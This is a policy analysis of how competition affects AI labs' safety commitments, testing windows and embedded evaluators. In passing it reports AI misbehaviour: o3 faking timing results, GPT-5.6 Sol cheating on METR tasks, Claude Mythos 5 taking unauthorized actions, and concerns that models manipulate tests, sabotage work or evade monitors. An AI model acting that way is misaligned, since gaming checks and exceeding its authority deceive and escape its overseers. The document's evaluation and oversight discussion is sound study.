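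Competition is *not shown* to deter a safety measure when no evidence links the measure's absence to rivals. For example, no developer delays its next training run until it can fully explain how its current model works. Competition would be a reason to reject such a rule, but no researcher can provide that explanation today, so developers would not have the rule even without rivals.

The claim is *contradicted* when the developer took the measure despite its rivals. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and kept its largest run on hold for longer, while SpaceX released a competitive model. This is good evidence that rivals did not deter a pause of this length after a public break-in, but not about whether competition would deter a six-month pause.

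### A hard case: from three months to six

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. It also required tests every three months to check whether better fine-tuning and tools had made the models more dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, kept the fourfold threshold but otherwise required a comprehensive assessment only after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The policy counts these improvements in calendar time because Anthropic had no better way to measure their effect.

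Anthropic's stated reason was that the three-month schedule had made teams prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reports that in the policy's first year the company completed one set of evaluations three days late, used the extra days to improve them, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. The announcement does not mention rivals.

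Outsiders disagreed about how much had changed. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* called the new rule weaker, partly because Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed. If Anthropic checked every two months, it might look after five and a half months and not again until seven and a half. The critique still called six months "fine for now", and pointed out that testing just before release delays the release and tempts companies to rush the tests.

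A commenter in the discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* was more suspicious of the looser wording elsewhere in the document. The commenter wrote that the CEO decides whether a model is safe enough and has a huge incentive to release it, since holding back might endanger the company. After a reply, the commenter withdrew part of the criticism, including the claim about how much the CEO decides. The remaining argument from incentives also cannot explain why this rule changed and others did not, because the incentive existed both before and after October 2024.

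The four premises do not fit the case well either. The three-month tests certainly take up skilled staff's time, but they followed the calendar rather than the launch schedule, so dropping half of them would not obviously bring any release forward. Competition might have caused the staff shortage if Anthropic could have hired more testers but chose to hire product engineers instead, though none of these sources shows that this happened.

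Anthropic's silence about rivals is more informative because, in a footnote to the same policy's section on policy changes, the company warned that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic was thus willing to name rivals as a reason for weakening a rule, but did not do so for this one. It may still have chosen to leave them out because "more thorough tests" is a more flattering reason.

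The right grade is *not shown*. An internal message about a launch that the tests had delayed, or testimony from someone on the testing team, would raise it. Outsiders can also check Anthropic's explanation, because if it is right, the tests after October 2024 should be more thorough than those before.

### Why developers' statements need care

A company gains from saying that competition makes caution too costly, because this shifts blame to its competitors and makes a broken promise look like a response to circumstances. This tends to produce too much *documented* evidence that competition deters safety measures. But a company also gains from being seen to bear the cost of caution, which inflates the evidence that competition does not deter them. Morningstar's analyst calls safety central to Anthropic's brand, and The State of AI argues that warnings about extinction have long helped the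 company stand out from other labs. When Anthropic suggested an internationally agreed slowdown in June 2026, days after it had filed confidentially to go public, Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused it of "doom marketing".

A company may also tell different audiences different things. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained in September that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, which is written for investors, as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to look like a normal business. A prospectus carries legal liability, so outright falsehoods are less likely there than in a blog post. But its risk factors list what might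 go wrong, and rarely explain why the company made a past decision.

Statements are most useful when the speaker loses something by making them or when outsiders can check them. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to make the accusation. Outsiders can check when OpenAI's pause began and ended and that a rival's release came in between, and a company that merely wanted to look careful could have chosen an easier way to do it. Anthropic's account of its 2024 change meets both conditions somewhat, since the company also admitted that it had missed its own deadline.

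## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

A developer's safety commitment can be unconditional or contingent on what its competitors do. A promise not to train a more powerful model until certain protections are in place, whatever other companies do, is unconditional. Contingent commitments can add caution, such as a promise to match any competitor that introduces a better safeguard, or reduce it, such as a clause letting the company relax its rules once a competitor has released a dangerous model without protection.

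Anthropic replaced an unconditional commitment with conditional ones in February 2026 and named competition as a reason. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had reserved the right to relax its own requirements.

### The promise of 2023

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risks acceptably low. It restated the promise at the start of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last edition before the rewrite. The promise worked through if-then rules, such as requiring stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely blank, because it did not yet know what such models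 would need.

In its post announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the old policy would make its staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and lead other developers to copy the policy. It also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade companies and governments to act. Anthropic already suspected that it could not meet some of the later requirements alone, such as preventing misuse by hackers working for a state, but it hoped governments would be helping by then. The written promise was unconditional, but Anthropic was counting on others to join in before keeping it became very expensive.

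Anthropic's promise also included an exception for competition well before the rewrite, in a 2024 footnote about rivals without equivalent protection.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates the safeguards the company plans to carry out regardless of what others do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. The company no longer promises to stop if it cannot meet the industry-wide safeguards.

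Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) explains the "collective action problem" behind this change. The old policy required Anthropic to bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did, but the danger to society depends on all of them. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to install safeguards while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that part of the reasoning was that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

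Anthropic's argument that a pause would make the world less safe needs more support than the claim that a pause would cost the company money. It holds only if Anthropic's presence at the frontier prevents more harm than its models add, and if its rivals would not slow down when it did. A paused company could also keep studying its existing models. Anthropic can reply that new dangers appear first in new models, so research on old ones would gradually matter less.

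The February post gives three reasons for the rewrite, and competition is only part of one of them. Another is that the thresholds turned out much vaguer than Anthropic had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

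Anthropic's next reason was that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and had come to put competitiveness and growth first. Its last reason was that a company acting alone might be unable to implement some of the later safeguards. Its example was SL5, the highest of five security levels for protecting model weights defined by the research institute RAND. RAND calls SL5 "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from national security agencies.

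A company without rivals would still have faced ambiguous tests and an unattainable security standard, but it could have waited, as the old promise required. Competition therefore helps explain why Anthropic dropped the promise instead of preparing to obey it, and there is documented evidence that competition weakened the promise. Anthropic says it could have quietly avoided the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but that it chose not to because this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

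### What Anthropic will not promise alone

Anthropic presents the two lists side by side for four kinds of dangerous ability. The table summarizes the lists as of July 2026.

| What models can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its filters, access controls and outside testing at least as strong as they are now | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
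| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections of at least the same strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection and response | Make a similar argument that also covers well-funded teams with expert staff |
| Carry out sabotage, for example inside an AI company, that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, how it monitors them, and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the models will not do this |
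| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, especially in AI | Launch ambitious security projects, log and analyze all critical development work, test alignment systematically, improve its internal attacks on its own safeguards, and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that neither users backed by leading states nor insiders, including the chief executive, gain significant help in causing a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves |

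The gap between Anthropic's own commitments and the industry recommendations is narrowest for known weapons. Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation continuously but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. It says much the same about sabotage, where it worries that models may learn to detect and manipulate tests. Both reasons would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors.

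The gap is wider for new kinds of weapon. Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections but doesn't say it expects to meet the industry recommendation, which also calls for much stronger protection of model weights. For automated research, it promises a long list of activities rather than the result that the recommendation calls for. Anthropic could log every experiment and still be unable to show that its own chief executive could not misuse a model. It says it expects broadly to lead the industry in reducing these risks but "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

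Even Anthropic's own plan is less binding than its old promise. Much of the plan comes from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published set of goals that the company grades itself against but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic says it will try not to lower goals merely because it has failed to reach them.

Anthropic has met some of these goals. By April 2026 it had launched its ambitious security projects. In February 2026 it also set a goal of building an internal method for defeating its own chemical and biological weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished on October 6, 2026, ahead of the January 1, 2027 deadline. The goal was not trivial, since Anthropic had expressed only "moderate confidence" in success.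 But the roadmap is designed to contain goals that Anthropic thinks it can achieve, so its record on them is weak evidence about whether it would have accepted a costly delay.

### Three promises about competitors

Anthropic kept some commitments to delay, which are in Appendix A of the policy, and each depends on the state of the competition. Two also apply only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if the effective computing power behind AI normally grew ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would mean growth of about 81-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count a model as highly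 capable if AI tools were merely preventing a slowdown.

In the scenario "Anthropic in the lead", the company has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed. It no longer has to wait once it stops believing it has a significant lead.

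The scenario "Competitors have strong safety measures" applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make such an argument. Anthropic will then at least match those competitors' overall reduction in risk, and will delay until it can.

"General upleveling" applies to models of any ability. If a rival introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

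The appendix omits the most likely case, in which Anthropic and two rivals are all close to building a highly capable model, and one rival has a convincing safety argument while the other has none. Anthropic is not in the lead, and because of the careless rival it cannot say that all its competitors have strong measures. It must try to copy any better safeguards from the careful rival, but it has no duty to wait. The least careful developer in a close race therefore determines whether Anthropic's strictest commitments apply, which is the problem Anthropic said it was trying to solve. The leading American developers' models were close in capability in 2026, so this case is plausible.

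These commitments apply when Anthropic has the least to lose by waiting. A company with a long lead can delay and still be first, and a company whose rivals are equally careful gives up little by matching their caution. The commitments still have some value, since a company may rush even when it is ahead. A promise to match careful rivals could also help several developers slow down together, if each made the same promise and could see that the others were keeping it.

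Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies. One possible source of that information is embedded evaluators, outside experts with the same access as employees. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, reported in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with such evaluators, and he proposed that the law require them. If every leading developer had them, they might supply the evidence that Appendix A requires.

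Readers of version 3.0 also asked whether Anthropic could pause outside these scenarios. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could pause whenever it saw fit. The current policy adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but neither statement obliges it to.

### When rivals' risks justify going ahead

In a close race, Anthropic may want to argue that its model is acceptable because other companies' models are already dangerous. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. Suppose rivals' models create a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe and a new Anthropic model would raise it to 5.2 percent. The absolute risk would be high, but the marginal risk from Anthropic's model would be only 0.2 percentage points.

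The weakness of this argument is that every developer can use it. If five developers have similar models, each can take the other four as given and call its own contribution small, although together they create the whole danger. The argument is stronger when a rival has published its model's weights, because no other company can recall them.

Anthropic allows itself to use the marginal risk argument but has made it harder to use without scrutiny. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its models, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, normally approve. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must also explicitly approve the report. When Anthropic relies even partly on this argument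 while the industry's overall risk is high, the report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and set out the benefits of continuing. It must also describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The approval rule does not stop Anthropic from taking the risk, and the company can redact the published report. But a future report that cited marginal risk would be unusually good evidence about competition, because it would identify a particular model and explain how rivals had affected the decision.

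### What the caution had cost

Anthropic's statements weaken the case that competition had already made safety too expensive. After describing the danger that careful developers will fall behind, the company adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". It rewrote the policy because it thought the situation was likely enough to prepare for. The rewrite is therefore evidence of what Anthropic expected competition to do, but it doesn't show that competition had yet forced the company to abandon a safeguard.

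The other statement concerns ASL-3, the only one of the stricter levels that Anthropic had put into practice. The company activated these safeguards in May 2025 and later reported that it had done so alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It did not publish a figure for the cost, and it had narrowed the security standard eight days before announcing the activation, so it met a somewhat easier standard than the one it had originally set. Even so, the report is more believable because it appeared in a post explaining why Anthropic could not promise more, where the company had every reason to stress the expense. Some rivals also introduced similar filters against biological weapons, so they came to bear part of the same cost.

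Anthropic continued to take costly precautions after dropping the promise. It paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On November 30 it announced that it had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors did not treat the delay as a disaster, though one morning's share price shows little about the eventual cost.

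In the November announcement, Amodei also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try this by itself for 14 days, so the wait it is asking for is about four to six times as long as the one it will adopt unilaterally. Competition is an obvious explanation for the difference, but Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step, and a company might start with a short trial even without rivals.

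In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Anthropic is offering to slow from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 when it should stop the car.

### OpenAI's right to adjust

OpenAI added an explicit exception for competition when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to the conditions quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall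 risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

The condition about staying more protective limits how far a race to the bottom could go. Suppose two developers had the same clause and one released a model with weak safeguards. The other could lower its own safeguards almost to that level but not below it, so the first could not use them to justify going lower. The clause could still let a careful developer drop almost to the standard of the most careless one. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met that condition.

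Both companies leave room to go ahead because of what rivals have done, although OpenAI's clause permits less caution and Anthropic's Appendix A requires more. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership decides whether to accept safety recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. Anthropic needs explicit approval from its full board and its trust if marginal risk is the deciding factor.

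Like Anthropic, OpenAI wrote its exception before it needed one. OpenAI said in the same 2025 framework that even without safeguards, its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. When Astra reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in September 2026, OpenAI added safeguards rather than relaxing them.

It is unclear whether the clause will be in OpenAI's new framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still assessing Astra under the old framework and linking to the April 2025 announcement, so the clause appears to have outlasted the Hugging Face break-in.

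Google DeepMind's chief executive has made a similar argument, though a remark is much weaker than a policy clause. Semafor reported that he and Amodei had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

### Broken promise or honest admission

Critics of the rewrite think Anthropic gave up the part of the policy that mattered. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* complains that Anthropic replaced a line that could have prevented a release with one that only documents it. The blog accepts Kaplan's argument that one company's pause would not make the world safer if everyone else kept going, but objects that nobody forced the industry's most safety-focused company to remove its founding promise.

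Anthropic's own review gives the critics some support. The company says the old policy pushed it to develop better filters because it needed them to comply, so a rule it could not easily escape had worked at least once.

Defenders reply that a promise a company will not keep is worth little and may mislead people. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company would not follow in practice. It finds the Risk Reports and the roadmap valuable, though both rely largely on Anthropic's description of itself. A member of Anthropic's board defended the more flexible system as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Ulysses did to resist the Sirens.

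The comparison with Ulysses supports Anthropic's critics as much as its defenders. Ulysses had his crew tie him up because he knew he would want to be free once he heard the song. Anthropic's own board could rewrite its policy, and the company did so before the temptation had fully arrived. But Ulysses was sure his ship would get past the Sirens, whereas Anthropic had promised to meet standards that might be impossible and could have been stuck indefinitely while its rivals continued.

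The two sides also disagree about who created the race. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that AI companies created the pressure they now cite by stalling regulation for years. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, he argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. This charge is weaker against Anthropic than against the industry, because Anthropic's chief executive publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws. But Anthropic helped set the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the company encourages others to race by racing to the frontier in order to lead on safety, and that it could set a good example from second place.

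Amodei accepts part of this. He writes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still influence others from behind, though less powerfully. He argues for staying in front because competition can also spread good practices. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one.

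The same influence could also weaken commitments. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to loosen their own commitments without adding anything in return. The rewrite cannot have inspired OpenAI's clause, which came before it, though Anthropic's 2024 footnote is older than both. A better test of the rewrite's influence will be whether OpenAI's new framework contains more exceptions for competition than the old one, or whether it adopts something like Anthropic's requirement that the board approve the use of such exceptions.

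## Longer testing before release

In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model. The same month, the Financial Times reported that the company had already cut its safety testing. According to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a copy of a ZDNET article about the story, eight OpenAI staff and outside testers told the newspaper they got "just days" for evaluations that would normally have taken several months.

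The testing window is the time between testers getting a nearly finished model and its release to customers. It matters most to outside testers. A developer's own staff can test a model throughout training, but METR, Apollo Research (which studies whether models secretly work against their developers), Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have usually had to fit their work into this window.

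### What testers do with the time

A model's score on a test depends partly on how hard the testers try. They experiment with prompts, give the model tools, and write scaffolds, which are programs that let it run commands, keep notes and retry after a mistake. Without enough of this work, called elicitation, testers underestimate what the model can do, and attackers can keep trying for months after the release. METR had only simple scaffolds ready when it tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and expected that more elicitation would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

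Testers also need time to check whether a model got a good score by cheating. During the same tests, o3 replaced a program's timing functions with code that reported artificially short times, according to the AI news site The Decoder. The problem had become much worse by June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, when it discarded the cheated attempts. METR considered none of these numbers robust, and relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research. With more time, testers could close the loopholes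 and run the tasks again.

Expert red-teaming, in which specialists attack a model and its safeguards, takes time because the experts are looking for weaknesses that nobody has listed. The American institute found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that got past its protections about half the time, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A few days of red-teaming can be very useful, but nobody knows how many more flaws the experts would have found in another month.

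Testers who study an early copy of a model may miss abilities or habits that it gains from further training before release. They also need to test a model before and after the developer adds safeguards. The first test measures what an attacker could get by defeating the safeguards, and the second measures how easily that happens, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. They found that GPT-4o and o1 both correctly answered 70 to 75 percent of a set of questions on dangerous chemistry. When they rewrote the questions as realistic requests for help with a weapon, GPT-4o complied half the time and o1 less than 15 percent of the time, a difference in risk that the first test alone would have missed.

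### From months to days

GPT-4 is the usual example of a long testing period. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* cites the Financial Times's figure of six months, which fits OpenAI's account that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch. Testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI’s Safety Gamble*, which briefly summarizes the Financial Times report. If so, a two-week test would have missed them. But testers in 2022 were starting almost from nothing, and later testers could reuse many of their methods.

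The best public list of later testing windows is in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. The list includes only models with published testing durations, so it may not be representative.

| Model and release date | Tester | Documented time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside experts recruited by OpenAI | About two and a half months |
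| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | British institute | 7 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
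| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | British institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | British institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | 8 days |

The table supports the complaint that testing windows are short, but it doesn't show them steadily shrinking. METR had less than a week with o1-preview in September 2024, seven months before the Financial Times story. It got more time with o3, and still more with GPT-5, which it could access four weeks before release. Anthropic, which has a stronger reputation for caution, gave the British institute three working days with Opus 4.6. The newspaper's sources spoke of days for testing o3, while the table gives METR at least two weeks. These accounts may both be right, because METR was only one of several groups testing that model.

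Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most kinds of severe risk. AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluators, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. Of the recent models in the table, only GPT-5 clearly reached that figure, and only if one counts the days METR had access rather than the days it worked.

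A short testing window can prevent a formal assessment. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, twelve days before the release. It declined to give a formal assessment because it concluded that developing suitable experiments would take a significant amount of time. In 2024, Anthropic gave a similar reason for lengthening the interval between its own tests.

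OpenAI rejected the charge of carelessness, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, defended its balance between speed and thoroughness. The company said it had automated many tests and tested versions close to the final one. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, it said outside assessors of o3 had received both early versions and the final launch candidates. Automation is a good defense when the tests are known in advance, since a program can repeat in hours what once took people weeks, but it helps much less with the kind of discovery that took two months with GPT-4.

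### Rationed access and expensive benchmarks

In July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face break-in became public, Axios published *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, in which some testers said they had days to test a model, where they once had weeks. Researchers also often had to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how much they could use it.

The cap on simultaneous runs can matter as much as the number of days. In an invented example, a tester wants to run 200 hacking tasks ten times each, at two hours per run. The tests take 33 days if the cap allows five runs at once, but a little over three days if it allows fifty. A developer could therefore provide much of the benefit of a longer window by giving testers more computing power, without delaying the launch.

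Money also limits testing, because existing tests are too easy for the strongest models. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, one that would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy such flaws, known as zero-days, for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. At those prices, a test with 20 flaws, the number OpenAI used in its Chrome test of Astra, would cost $1 million to $2 million. OpenAI used recently disclosed flaws, which were cheaper, but a test built on them soon becomes outdated.

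A few million dollars is a lot for a small evaluator but almost nothing for a frontier developer. METR could afford it, since it says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. One developer told Canal that he didn't need to buy anything, because its model could find new flaws on the open internet. That suggestion looks reckless after the Hugging Face incident.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blames the testers' weak bargaining position for all these problems. Companies give access voluntarily, he told Axios, so testers have to "stay on their good side". For example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR changed none of its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

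### Late and missing reports

The public cannot judge a developer's testing if the developer publishes the results late or never. OpenAI launched Deep Research, a research agent built on o3, before publishing its system card, and at first said only that the model posed a "medium" risk. Bowen and colleagues found no reported safety evaluation for DeepSeek's R1. For Llama 3.1, Meta made one vague statement that it had not detected a meaningful increase in attackers' abilities.

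A developer that did not publish a report may still have run the tests and kept the results private, which would save little time in a race. The gaps matter most for DeepSeek and Meta, which published their models' weights and so cannot recall them.

### Trials slower than the models

Some studies measure people, so they take months no matter how much computing power a developer has. In a typical wet-lab trial, researchers recruit volunteers with little training and ask them to carry out laboratory procedures relevant to a biological weapon, some with a model's help and some without. Recruitment is slow, cells take time to grow, and beginners have to repeat failed steps. The trial can test whether a model's knowledge helps a person do the work, which a written exam cannot.

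The trial that Anthropic supported took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. In late 2026, OpenAI replaced Astra after about ten weeks. At that pace, a flagship model tested in a six-month trial would be replaced at least twice before the trial ended.

The delay affects some results more than others. If a trial finds that an older model helps beginners a great deal, its successor probably does too, unless the developer has improved the safeguards. A finding of no help may not apply to the successor. Slow trials can therefore justify precautions for later models but can rarely show that precautions are unnecessary.

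A developer that wanted the trial's results before release would have to hold the model back until the trial ended. Anthropic instead applied the stricter safeguards while it was still uncertain whether the model needed them. For biological weapons this is a sensible substitute for waiting, since the filters exist and Anthropic has called their cost reasonable. The extra months of testing are worth much less if the developer will install the same filters whatever the trial finds. Applying safeguards early does not help with dangers that have no reliable safeguard, such as a capable model that hides its intentions from its developer.

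### Testers inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on September 12.

Anthropic began first. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. METR had been working there since August on a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of two and a half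 full-time staff for eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews and no payment from Anthropic. Few of the groups in the table above had nearly this much time.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Competition did not stop Anthropic from showing METR this evidence, but it is Anthropic's stated reason for limiting what METR could publish.

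OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements for "embedded assessors," described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyze models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out, among other things, whether training rewards models for subverting their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December checking whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception and cheating.

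The terms are much tighter than Altman's pledge suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships and that the industry has no standards yet for embedded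 assessment.

### Whether the window still matters

Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, thinks the moment of release matters much less than it used to, because a capable, misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal testing. The Hugging Face incident supports this view because it happened during internal testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that nobody could have caught the problem by examining a finished model. Embedded evaluators benefit from this argument because it supports giving them more access. But METR also found with GPT-5.6 Sol that outsiders cannot answer some questions, including whether training had merely taught a model to evade its monitors.

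Embedded testers can also build tasks while a model is still training, since this slow work may delay the launch if it is left until afterward. If testers know the developer's tools and have practiced on earlier versions, they may need only a few days to repeat their tests on the final one. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR separated testing from launch schedules entirely. It assessed several companies at once, using their most capable internal models, and plans to repeat the exercise periodically.

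Testing for misuse is harder to move earlier. The danger that a customer will use a model to make a weapon begins at release and depends on the final model and its filters, which may not exist until shortly before then. OpenAI's four agreements mostly concern how models behave in training and internal use, so they do little to replace the weeks that biologists and hackers would want with the finished product. METR has kept doing both kinds of work, publishing a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 while some of its staff were working inside Anthropic.

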